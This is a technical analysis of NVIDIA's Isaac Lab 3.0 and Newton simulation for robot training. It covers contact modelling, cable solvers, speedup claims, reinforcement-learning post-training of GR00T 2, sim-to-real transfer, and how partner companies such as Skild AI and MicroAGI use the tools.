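| Setting | Reach for a point | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Solver steps per simulated second | 60 | 240 |
| Most contacts allowed per copy | 20 | 1,000 |
| Shape of the friction limit | Pyramid, faster | Cone, more accurate |
| Stiffness of friction relative to pressing | 1 | 1,000 |

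The contact numbers are upper limits, so the arm won't normally make 1,000 contacts with a cube. The last setting makes friction much stiffer, which stops the cube from creeping out of the gripper. A cube is much easier to simulate than a connector, since it has six flat faces and doesn't have to fit into anything.

Connectors are also hard to simulate because of their shape. Many engines speed up collision checks by replacing a complicated object with simple convex shapes, which have no hollows. A socket replaced by a single convex shape becomes a solid block that nothing can go into. Engineers can build the socket from several convex pieces instead, but small errors in the pieces change the fit.

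Newton can instead use a *signed distance field*, a three-dimensional grid that stores the distance from each point to the nearest surface, with negative values inside the object. If a grid point on the plug has a distance of −0.02 mm from the socket, the two overlap there by 0.02 mm. NVIDIA's sample code for assembly uses a grid of up to 128 points. Across a part 64 mm long, the points would be about half a millimetre apart, which is coarser than the clearance of many connectors. Newton can be more precise than this because it estimates where the surface lies between the points, but a sharp edge may still come out slightly rounded.

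Newton also offers *hydroelastic* contacts, which spread the pressure over an area. Ordinary solvers apply forces at separate points, and a single point can't resist twisting. In the simplest case, the pressure $p$ increases with the depth of overlap $d$:

$$p = k\,d.$$

The sample code sets $k$ to $10^{11}$ pascals per metre, so an overlap of one thousandth of a millimetre gives a pressure of 100,000 pascals, or 10 newtons over a square centimetre. This method allows a gripper to hold a gear without it spinning between the fingers, and it can produce realistic data for simulated touch sensors. However, it requires more computation for every contact.

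### Cables, cloth and soft objects

Docca writes that Isaac Lab can now model cables and cloth because it is more closely integrated with Newton. Isaac Lab could already simulate some deformable objects with PhysX, so the improvement is mainly in Newton's solvers and how they interact with the robot.

The solver for these objects is Vertex Block Descent (VBD). It treats a cable as a chain of points, cloth as a mesh of triangles, and a solid such as a rubber part as a mesh of tiny pyramids. At each time step of length $h$, it looks for the positions $x$ that minimise

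$$\frac{1}{2h^2}(x-y)^\top M (x-y) + E(x),$$

where $y$ is where the points would go if they were not connected, $M$ contains their masses and $E$ is the energy stored in stretching and bending. VBD moves one point at a time to reduce the total while its neighbours stay still. Points that don't affect each other can move simultaneously, which suits a graphics chip.

Other solvers include the material point method (MPM), which simulates sand and similar materials, and Disney Research's Kamino, which simulates mechanisms whose parts form closed loops, such as a leg with parallel rods.

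When a robot pushes a cable into a socket, MuJoCo-Warp usually computes the robot and VBD computes the cable. NVIDIA's code for a similar job, connecting a refrigerator's water hose, coordinates the two in a cycle:

1. MuJoCo-Warp applies the forces that the cable exerted on the gripper in the previous step.
2. It moves the robot forward by one time step.
3. The software copies the gripper's new position and velocity into the cable simulation.
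4. VBD moves the cable and computes its contact with the copied gripper.
5. The software saves the resulting forces for the next cycle.

The cable's force always reaches the simulated robot one time step late. At 240 steps a second, the delay is about 4 milliseconds, which rarely matters for a loose cable. With a stiff cable and a light gripper, such delays can make the simulation overshoot and shake, so engineers may need shorter time steps.

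The simulated materials also need realistic physical properties. NVIDIA's sample cable is 6 mm thick and has a bending stiffness of 3 N·m², if the units in the code are right. That is about two thirds the stiffness of a solid aluminium rod of the same thickness, and far stiffer than an ordinary network cable. The value is fine for demonstrating the software, but someone training a robot for a real job would have to measure the real cable. NVIDIA's partner Lightwheel takes such measurements to prepare objects for Newton.

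In the June beta, VBD was still experimental, and the only ready-made manipulation tasks that used it were lifting a soft object and lifting cloth. MicroAGI's Ethernet project is therefore a useful early test of how the finished version handles cables.

### The claim of 2.5 times the throughput

According to Docca, training in Isaac Lab 3.0 on Newton reached up to 2.5 times the throughput of version 2.3 on PhysX in a dexterous manipulation benchmark where the policy learned from camera images. Throughput normally means the number of simulated steps completed per second, counting the time spent rendering images and running the policy. At 2.5 times the throughput, a ten-hour training run would take four hours if the policy needed the same number of steps to learn.

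"Up to" means 2.5 is the best result, so a buyer can't use it to predict the gain on another task or chip. The gain will depend on how many robots run in parallel, how large the camera images are and how many contacts the solver has to process. The comparison also changes both the Isaac Lab version and the engine, so it doesn't isolate Newton's share of the gain. Running version 3.0 with PhysX on the same benchmark would separate the effects of the two changes.

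A simple formula suggests that a faster engine may not explain everything. If a fraction $f$ of the training time goes on physics and a new engine makes the physics $k$ times faster, the whole run becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

times faster. If physics took 40% of the original time, even an infinitely fast engine would speed up training by only 1.67 times. To reach 2.5 times, NVIDIA must have sped up parts of the process that originally took at least 60% of the time. Drawing images is expensive when a policy learns from cameras, so a faster renderer may have contributed.

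An earlier figure also suggests that Newton accounts for only part of the speedup. NVIDIA reported that the Newton beta was up to 65% faster than PhysX at manipulating an object within a robot hand. If Newton contributed a factor of 1.65 in the new benchmark too, other changes would have to contribute another factor of about 1.5. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different versions of Newton and perhaps different tasks.

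Faster physics will probably help less with post-training GR00T than with training the policies used in many simulated tasks, which are small networks that take little time to run. GR00T N1.7 is far larger, so running and updating it for many robots is likely to take much of the time, and a faster engine doesn't speed up that part.

### MuJoCo as a rival and a component

MuJoCo is both an alternative to Isaac Lab and the source of Newton's main solver. NVIDIA recommends MuJoCo for quick prototypes because it is light and easy to use, and Isaac Lab for complex scenes, realistic sensors and training on many chips. Newton uses MuJoCo's method for computing contacts, so a laboratory that chooses Isaac Lab over MuJoCo may get the same physics for a simple rigid object. It mainly gains the software around the engine and Newton's extra methods for complicated shapes and soft materials.

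NVIDIA's largest reported speedups compare MuJoCo-Warp with MJX, an earlier version of MuJoCo for graphics chips and similar hardware. On an RTX PRO 6000 chip, MuJoCo-Warp was 252 times faster for locomotion and 475 times faster for manipulation. Its reported advantage over PhysX is far smaller. NVIDIA also found that moving from an RTX 4090 to the RTX PRO 6000 sped up MuJoCo-Warp by up to 44% and MJX by up to 75%, so the gap between them can change with the chip.

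MuJoCo-Warp is also open source, so developers can use it without Isaac Lab. It may be enough for training a simple walking policy. Isaac Lab is more useful when the policy needs thousands of realistic camera images or the robot has to handle a cable.

### Choosing a renderer

A renderer draws the images that the simulated cameras record. Isaac Lab can combine the views from many cameras into one large image, which takes less time than drawing each view separately. In 3.0, the engineer can also choose the renderer at launch, much as they choose the physics engine.

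Newton's renderer is simple and fast. Besides colour images, it can output the distance to each surface or a label for each object. Isaac Sim's RTX renderer produces much more realistic light, shadows and reflections. OVRTX is a related renderer that developers install separately. A drawer policy that uses only distances may do well with Newton's renderer, but a robot that has to find a clear plastic plug on a shiny table probably needs realistic reflections.

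Isaac Lab can add realism without requiring every detail to be built by hand, either by including scenes reconstructed from photographs or by using a Cosmos 3 model to turn simulated depth images into realistic video. The second method can give one training scene many appearances, but the video model may change a small detail that matters, such as the edge of a socket. The physics engine would still use the original shape, so the policy would learn from images that don't quite match it.

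### Scenes built by agents, and GRAIL

Each object in a training scene needs a mass, a collision shape and surface properties, and the task needs a reward. Docca reports that researchers can now have AI agents set up environments in Isaac Lab 3.0 using "simulation-ready" objects, which already include such physical data. NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* (2026) describes developers giving agents instructions in ordinary language, reviewing the results and asking for changes.

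The review matters because a mistake in a scene can go unnoticed. If an agent rewards the robot for bringing the plug close to the socket but forgets to reward insertion, the robot may learn to hold the plug against the rim. If the agent gives a steel gear the weight of a plastic one, the policy may train well and then fail on the physical gear. An agent can also help catch such errors. MicroAGI has automated both creating its simulations and calibrating them, which means adjusting simulated properties until they match the real equipment.

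GRAIL, one of NVIDIA's two finalists for the best paper awards at CoRL, addresses the shortage of scenes. Docca describes it as a pipeline that generates 3D objects and scenes for robot learning. Its full title, *Generating Humanoid Loco-Manipulation from World Models*, indicates that it is for tasks in which a humanoid both walks and handles objects.

Generating a cupboard for such a robot is harder than generating a picture of one. The door has to be a separate part with a hinge in the right place, and the inside has to be modeled even if no camera has recorded it. GRAIL's approach is promising for household tasks, where training on hundreds of different cupboards helps a policy and small errors in size do little harm. It is less suited to connectors, because the manufacturer's design files already give their exact shape.

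### Practice after imitation

Isaac Lab 3.0 includes a library called Isaac RL Post Training (RLPT), which improves models like GR00T through reinforcement learning. GR00T first learns by imitation. In general terms, imitation adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions more likely:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. GR00T's flow-matching loss serves the same purpose. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more reward in its own attempts:

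$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count more than late ones.

The difference matters when the robot makes a mistake that the operator never made. Suppose every demonstration shows a plug going straight into the socket. If the robot brings the plug in one millimetre too far left, the policy has no example to copy. In reinforcement learning, some attempts will happen to slide the plug along the rim until it drops in, and the reward makes that movement more likely next time. The policy can eventually become faster or more reliable than the person who demonstrated the task.

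Imitation is still a useful first stage. If the only reward comes when the plug clicks into place, an untrained policy may never receive it and so have nothing to learn from. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed about 800 times in 4,096 parallel attempts.

The beta of Isaac Lab 3.0 supported this kind of training through RLinf, a separate open-source project. Isaac Lab's *RL Post-Training for VLA Models* describes three stages: collecting demonstrations in simulation, training the model to imitate them, and improving it with PPO or a similar algorithm. RLinf's *RL with IsaacLab* gives a worked example of using PPO to train a Franka arm to stack cubes from camera images and a written instruction. RLPT probably follows a similar procedure, though it may not use the same code.

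PPO needs the probability of each action, but models like GR00T, which produce movements by gradually removing noise, don't directly provide it. A common solution is to add a little new noise at each denoising step. Each step then has a known probability, and the algorithm can multiply these together.

Reinforcement learning also rewards movements that work only because the simulation is wrong, a problem that imitation largely avoids. If the simulated socket lets a plug pass through its edge at high speed, the policy may learn to ram the plug in. It may exploit the error more as it gets better at earning reward.

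### The sim-to-real gap

If a policy succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 70% of the time on the physical robot, the sim-to-real gap is 25 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from wrong values in the simulation, such as too much friction or too little weight, and part comes from things the simulation leaves out. O'Shei (*RoboDojo brings bimanual tasks to Isaac Lab*, 2026) warns that a policy can jam or drop parts as soon as it encounters delayed sensor readings and backlash, the small amount of play between a robot's gears. Real camera images can also differ from simulated ones in ways that confuse the policy.

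Engineers can reduce the gap by measuring the robot and correcting the simulation, a process called *system identification*. Isaac Sim 6.2 has tools that estimate the delay between a command and the robot's response, and replay the same movements before and after tuning to check the improvement. Isaac Lab also has models of how a robot's motors respond to commands.

Measurements are never perfect, and objects differ, so engineers usually combine them with *domain randomisation*. Each simulated robot gets slightly different physical properties, and the policy has to work for all of them:

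$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\big[R(\theta, \xi)\big].$$

The symbol $\xi$ stands for one set of properties, $P$ for the range from which the software draws them, and $R$ for the average reward the policy receives with those properties. For the Ethernet cable, the engineer might vary its stiffness by 30% and the socket's position by a millimetre, and delay the camera images by a random amount. If the real values fall within these ranges, the policy has a good chance of working.

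If the ranges are too narrow, the real cable may fall outside them, but ranges that are too wide may make the policy slow and cautious, or prevent it from learning at all. Automatic domain randomisation, which NVIDIA supported for dexterous tasks in Isaac Lab 2.3, starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. Randomisation helps less with effects that the simulation doesn't include. For example, varying the friction of a gear from 0.3 to 0.7 won't teach a policy to handle backlash.

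Most published transfers from Newton to physical robots are for walking. In NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation*, researchers trained a policy for the four-legged ANYmal robot on Newton, checked it on PhysX and then ran it on the physical robot with ETH Zurich. Isaac Lab's developers did the same with a walking policy for the Unitree G1. These transfers succeeded, but walking tolerates small errors at contacts.

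There is good evidence from before Newton that contact-heavy policies can transfer too. In *AutoMate* (2024), Tang, Akinola and colleagues trained policies in simulation to fit together 80 pairs of parts, each with a success rate of at least 80%. They reported similar or better success on physical robots without further training. The Isaac Lab beta included AutoMate's tasks on PhysX, so the older engine was already good enough for some assembly work.

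NVIDIA expects Newton's distance fields and pressure-based contacts to make such transfer more reliable, and is working with Skild AI to train policies for assembling computer racks. In its account of that work, NVIDIA reports no success rates on physical robots. The best test would be to train the same insertion policy on PhysX and on Newton, with equally careful tuning and the same randomisation, and run both on the same robot arm. Isaac Lab 3.0 makes that experiment much easier to set up, and a few hundred attempts with each policy would be enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points.

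## What the partners did with the technology

Docca's post names 13 companies and universities as partners in everything NVIDIA presented in Austin, including the simulation tools and benchmarks, so being on the list doesn't necessarily mean that a partner uses GR00T 2. The post describes MicroAGI, Foxconn, Siemens and Nexuni as working with GR00T 2, but only Siemens is on the partner list. Skild AI, the partner with the best-documented work, sells its own robot model.

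| Company | NVIDIA technology | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | Isaac Lab, Isaac Sim, Newton, Cosmos | Training its own robot model | Paid deployments of that model |
| FieldAI | Cosmos, Isaac simulation tools | Training its own robot model | Development |
| Flexion | Unclear, probably simulation | Probably humanoid control | Testing |
| RLWRLD | Unclear, also develops a benchmark with NVIDIA | Standards for humanoid AI | Joint research |
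| Ambi Robotics | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| MicroAGI | GR00T 2, Isaac Lab 3.0, Newton | Swapping Ethernet cables | Prototype or trial |
| Foxconn | GR00T 2 | Server manufacturing | "Applying" |
| Siemens | GR00T 2 | Various industrial uses | "Evaluating" |
| Nexuni | GR00T 2 | Handling laundry | "Testing" |

### Skild AI and the Steel solver

Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company, builds the Skild Brain, a model meant to control any kind of robot. On the day of the GR00T 2 launch, it released Steel, a physics solver it had developed with NVIDIA. Steel is part of Newton and computes how rigid objects and robot joints move and touch. WATTBA's *Skild AI geeft snelle simulator voor robottraining vrij* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, reports that the code is free to use and change under the Apache 2.0 licence.

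Steel is most useful for training many kinds of robots at once on a single graphics chip, which a company with one model for all robots needs to do. Different robots require different amounts of computation. For example, the matrix of masses and inertias in MuJoCo's contact formula has $7 \times 7 = 49$ entries for an arm with seven joints and $24 \times 24 = 576$ for a hand with 24. Software that reserved equal space for both would waste more than 90% of the arm's space. Steel tracks how much computation each simulation needs and groups robots with similar numbers of joints.

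Skild tested Steel from 7 to 9 November on one RTX PRO 6000 chip.

| Test | Compared with | Result for Steel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, run separately | PhysX | Faster on 19, almost 4 times as fast on average |
| 20 tasks, run separately | MuJoCo-Warp | About a third faster |
| Mixtures of 5 to 20 kinds of task | PhysX | 9 to 13 times as many steps per second |
| 20 kinds of task, over 61,000 simulations | PhysX | About 11 GB of memory instead of 29 GB |

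The figure of 13 times depends partly on which version of PhysX Skild chose. Skild used the one in Isaac Sim 6.1, but WATTBA notes that Skild reported the version in Isaac Sim 6.0 running the mixed tests up to 2.7 times faster. If the full 2.7-fold speedup applied to every mixture, Steel's lead over the older version would be about three to five times. Steel's gain over MuJoCo-Warp is much smaller, and that comparison is more relevant to a laboratory that already uses Newton.

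Skild also measured only the physics, without cameras, rewards or learning, so a whole training run will speed up by less. The lower memory use may matter as much as the speed, because it lets an engineer simulate more robots on the same chip. Skild has published the code and the test setup, so other researchers can check the results.

### How Skild uses simulation for its own model

Like GR00T 2, Skild's robots learn partly from human video, but the company doesn't think video is enough. Its co-founder Abhinav Gupta told The Next Web (2026) that if it were, anyone could become Roger Federer by watching him play. Skild's robots also practise in simulation under varied conditions, which teaches them to recover when something goes wrong. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make GR00T 2 insert parts precisely, which is consistent with Gupta's view.

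Skild AI trains its model with Isaac Lab and Isaac Sim, and uses Cosmos to generate and vary synthetic data. Dataconomy reports that Skild AI has also used Newton with Isaac Lab to train policies for assembling racks of graphics chips. The training covers inserting connectors, placing boards and fastening parts.

In a more experimental project, *Physical Self-Play* (2026), Skild AI trained a policy to play football in Isaac Sim. Its only objective was to score, and it played against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. The policy could barely walk for the first few months of simulated time, but it later learned to get up after a fall. Skild argues that models trained on human data can't exceed human ability and that self-play could remove this limit. This is plausible for football, where a goal is easy to detect and an opponent keeps creating new situations, but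 a task such as plugging in a cable has no obvious equivalent of the opponent.

Skild released S1, the model it sells, in August 2026. An operator records one video of a task, and S1 uses it as a prompt, without further training. NVIDIA reports that in one test, a robot began potting a plant on its own 11 minutes after the Skild team started recording the demonstration. S1 succeeded at about 66% of the steps in new multi-step tasks, compared with 9% for a similar AI system.

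The 66% success rate is for single steps rather than whole tasks. A robot with that rate would finish a ten-step task less than 2% of the time if it couldn't recover from a failed step. S1 can recover from some errors, so it may do better, but NVIDIA's account includes no completion rate for whole tasks. GR00T 2's 71% success rate after one demonstration is for whole tasks, though probably much shorter ones.

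Skild also estimates that one video is worth about 380 hands-on training examples, which would take a person 50 to 100 hours to collect. That is 8 to 16 minutes per example, whereas GR00T 2's demonstrations in the 50-task test lasted about half a minute each. Skild's estimate therefore doesn't mean S1 learns more from one video than GR00T 2 does from five demonstrations.

### Skild's robots on NVIDIA's assembly line

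Skild has gone further than research and trials. NVIDIA reports that Skild reached an annual revenue run rate of $100 million ten months after its first commercial deployment, and that it has more than 60 deployment partnerships in fields such as manufacturing, logistics, inspection and food preparation. A run rate is usually recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so Skild had not necessarily earned $100 million. NVIDIA does not break the revenue figure down by customer or robot, and some partnerships may be small pilots.

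The deployment most relevant to the launch is in the assembly of NVIDIA's Blackwell computer systems with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. In March, Skild AI was "planning to ship" its model to control two-armed robots on the production lines. By late August, The Next Web reported that the model was running on assembly lines at NVIDIA's factory in Houston. NVIDIA wrote more cautiously that month that the three companies "are deploying" the model. It described one demonstrated job, in which a robot installs a busbar (a metal bar that distributes electrical power) and a limit block, and fastens 16 screws.

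Skild's model is probably doing some production work in Houston, but it's hard to tell how much. NVIDIA's description doesn't include the number of systems assembled, the time per system or how often a person has to step in. Even a small error rate would matter in a job with this many steps. If the robot fastened each screw correctly 99% of the time, it would get all 16 right in only about 85% of systems ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$).

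The Houston deployment is good evidence that a robot model trained largely with Isaac tools can be useful in a factory, but it isn't evidence for GR00T 2, because the robots run Skild's model. Wessling, a journalist at The Robot Report, quotes Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, as saying that S1 is already helping in production and helping the company win customers faster.

### FieldAI, Flexion, RLWRLD and Ambi Robotics

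FieldAI develops software that lets robots work in places such as construction sites, where the surroundings change and there may be no map. Like Skild, it is building a general robot model. NVIDIA has said that both companies use its Cosmos video models to generate data, along with its Isaac simulation tools. That statement doesn't show that FieldAI uses GR00T 2 or had moved to Isaac Lab 3.0 by November, and it doesn't connect the tools to a particular robot or a measured result.

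Flexion is a Swiss company that develops control software for humanoids. A picture caption in The Robot Report lists it with RLWRLD and Skild AI among developers "already using NVIDIA's latest technology". The phrase could refer to the GR00T model or the Isaac Lab simulation tools. Flexion most likely uses the simulation tools, since developers usually teach humanoids to walk and balance by trial and error in simulation. The caption is evidence of testing, but not of a successful deployment.

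In June, RLWRLD (2026), a South Korean company that builds AI for humanoids, announced DexBench, a project with NVIDIA to develop industry standards for humanoid AI. The project is about measuring robots rather than putting them to use. A good test of five-fingered hands would fill a gap, since neither RoboCasa365 nor RoboDojo's simulation includes such hands.

Ambi Robotics makes robots that sort parcels in warehouses. In Docca's partner list, Skild's name links to Steel and Dexmate's links to its study of coding agents, but Ambi's links only to its home page, so it is unclear which NVIDIA technology Ambi used or for what. Ambi has customers for its sorting robots, but that alone doesn't show that its work with NVIDIA's new software is a paid deployment.

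### Swapping an Ethernet cable

MicroAGI's project is the best example of how GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 can work together. A YAM arm has to unplug one Ethernet cable and plug in another. According to Docca, MicroAGI automated how the simulation was created and calibrated, then used reinforcement learning to post-train GR00T 2 in that simulation. Docca's account is a few lines long, so the details below describe how such a project would normally work.

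1. **Building the simulation.** AI agents write the code for a scene with the arm, a panel of sockets and the cables. They also have to include the small plastic clip that locks an Ethernet plug in place. Without it, the simulated robot would learn to pull the plug straight out, and the physical robot would tug at a locked plug or break the clip.

2. **Calibrating it.** For this, the agents need measurements of the real equipment. One simple way to measure a cable's stiffness is to clamp it so that one end sticks out horizontally, and see how far the end droops. For a small droop $\delta$, the bending stiffness is

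$$B = \frac{wL^4}{8\delta},$$

where $w$ is the cable's weight per metre and $L$ is the length sticking out. If 30 cm of a cable that weighs 0.35 newtons per metre droops by 5 cm, then $B$ is about 0.007 N·m². The cable in NVIDIA's sample code, at 3 N·m², is more than 400 times stiffer. A policy trained on the sample cable would expect the plug to point wherever the gripper points it, when a real one held by the cable would hang down.

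3. **Practising.** GR00T 2 attempts the swap in many copies of the scene, and Newton computes the contact and the bending of the cable. The reward might depend on whether the old plug comes out undamaged and the new one clicks into place. Domain randomisation would make the policy less dependent on perfect calibration.

4. **Moving to the physical arm.** The trained policy receives images from real cameras and controls the YAM arm. If it fails more often than in simulation, the engineers can use the failures to find out what the simulation got wrong, then calibrate and train again.

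Docca's description of the project doesn't include a success rate. The closest published results are NVIDIA's own success rates of 88 to 96% on three precise insertion tasks, also after reinforcement learning. They suggest that a GR00T 2 policy can learn to insert a plug reliably, but to swap a cable the robot also has to squeeze the clip, pull out the right cable without disturbing the ones next to it and pick up the new one. If it succeeded at 90% of swaps, it would need help with about five of the 48 cables on a large network switch. Pulling out the wrong cable in a working data centre could also do more harm than leaving a swap unfinished.

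Docca names no customer or site for the project, so it is best described as a prototype or trial. The project's most useful contribution may be the automated simulation. If engineers need weeks to build and calibrate a scene for each new connector, reinforcement learning is worthwhile only for jobs that a robot will repeat many thousands of times. Agents that could build and calibrate the scene in a day would make reinforcement learning practical for much smaller jobs. To judge this, a buyer would need to know how long MicroAGI's agents took and how many of their mistakes a person had to correct.

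### Foxconn, Siemens and Nexuni

Docca uses a different verb for each of the other three companies that work with GR00T 2. Foxconn is "applying" the model to factory automation for server manufacturing, which suggests that it has chosen a use and is working on it, but doesn't mean that GR00T 2 is already assembling servers for customers. NVIDIA's most relevant published result is that a pair of Sharpa hands installed memory modules in GB300 servers with an 85% success rate. At that rate, a robot would leave two or three modules in a 16-module server for a person to fix.

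Siemens, the German industrial company, is "evaluating" GR00T 2 across industrial uses, so it may not have chosen a specific use yet. Nexuni is "testing" it for handling laundry, which is difficult because cloth takes a new shape every time the robot picks it up. DreamZero had no clear advantage over the VLAs at folding shirts, so Nexuni's results would help show whether GR00T 2 does better. None of the three examples is evidence of a paid deployment of GR00T 2.

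Foxconn works with both GR00T 2 and Skild's model, in both cases on computer hardware. It may want to compare the two, or each may suit different jobs. Either way, this large manufacturer evidently doesn't see NVIDIA's free model as a reason to stop working with a company that sells one.

### NVIDIA as supplier, investor and competitor

NVIDIA sells the chips that companies need to train and run robot models, and it gives away models and software that make those chips more useful. A company that adopts GR00T 2 might post-train it on an RTX 5090 and run it on a Jetson Thor computer inside the robot. If the free model leads to more robots, NVIDIA can earn more from hardware than it gives up by not charging for the model.

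NVIDIA also earns money when partners train rival models on its hardware, as Skild did with S1. It therefore has little reason to want those companies to fail. Training a large model from scratch takes far more computing than adapting GR00T 2 with a few demonstrations, so NVIDIA could lose some sales if every start-up switched to the free model.

NVIDIA also has a financial interest in some of these start-ups. Hoodline (2026) reports that NVentures, NVIDIA's venture capital arm, took part in Skild's funding round of about $1.4 billion in January. The Robot Report reports that at a forum with South Korean start-ups, NVIDIA announced an investment in Point2 and said it planned to invest in RLWRLD, Motif Technologies and Upstage.

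These ties affect how much weight the partners' results deserve. NVIDIA is Skild's supplier, investor and development partner, and the computers that Skild's robots assemble in Houston are NVIDIA products. The robots may work very well, but results from a factory with no stake in Skild's success would be more convincing. NVIDIA also plans to invest in RLWRLD while working with it on standards for humanoid AI, which NVIDIA's own models would presumably have to meet. That is a good reason for other organisations to help choose DexBench's tasks and run its tests, though it doesn't make DexBench unfair.

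### Whether a free model squeezes start-ups

易 argues that NVIDIA's open models put pressure on start-ups building robot models, because they give robot makers less reason to pay for a model or train one from scratch. General reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic may add to that pressure by taking over some of the remaining work.

A simple calculation shows how the first kind of pressure works. Suppose a robot performs $n$ operations a day and each failure costs $c$ in a worker's time. If a start-up's model has a success rate of $p_s$ and the free one has $p_f$, the better model saves

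$$n\,c\,(p_s - p_f)$$

a day. With 1,000 operations, a cost of $2 per failure, and success rates of 99% and 95%, it saves $80 a day, or $20,000 over 250 working days. The start-up can't charge more than that per robot unless its model has other advantages. If the next free model reaches 98%, the saving drops to $5,000, even though the start-up's own model is as good as before.

In the start-ups' defence, 易 argues that neither GR00T 2 nor Claude Fable 5.2 has been shown to work reliably for long periods in a complex factory. Precise handling, touch, control of contact forces and recovery from errors still need a lot of engineering. A company with data from real sites, experience with customers and the know-how to adapt its software to different hardware could keep an advantage. But 易 also warns that technical abilities that are rare now may soon become standard across the industry.

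The start-up doesn't necessarily control the data from its deployments, which weakens the argument about data. NVIDIA notes that Skild can use experience from its commercial deployments to improve its general model only where customer agreements permit. Foxconn and Siemens could post-train GR00T 2 on recordings from their own factories without a start-up's help. Data from real sites may therefore help large manufacturers as much as the companies that supply them.

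Because GR00T 2 can learn from five demonstrations, a large collection of site data is also less necessary to get a robot started. The data is still valuable for reliability, and if a factory needs 99.9% success, most of the work comes after the robot reaches 95%. A year of operation will probably include the bent connector that turns up once a month and the reflection that confuses a camera on sunny afternoons, but a five-minute recording session won't.

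Skild's decisions suggest that it sees deployment as an important part of its business. Wessling reports that Skild acquired Fetch Robotics, a maker of warehouse robots, and that Pathak described the purchase as a way to get people who could deploy robots and scale up. Skild also has partnerships with the robot makers ABB Robotics and Universal Robots. Even with a free model, a factory still needs technicians to install a robot, connect it to the factory's other machines and repair it when it stops working.

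The pressure is probably greatest on start-ups that train a general model from scratch but have few customers. They have many of the same costs as Skild without its revenue, and each free release from NVIDIA raises the performance they have to beat. A company like MicroAGI, by contrast, sells or hopes to sell a robot that does a particular job, so a better free model saves it money. The risk is that it depends on NVIDIA, which hasn't yet published GR00T 2's licence and could stop releasing its best models.
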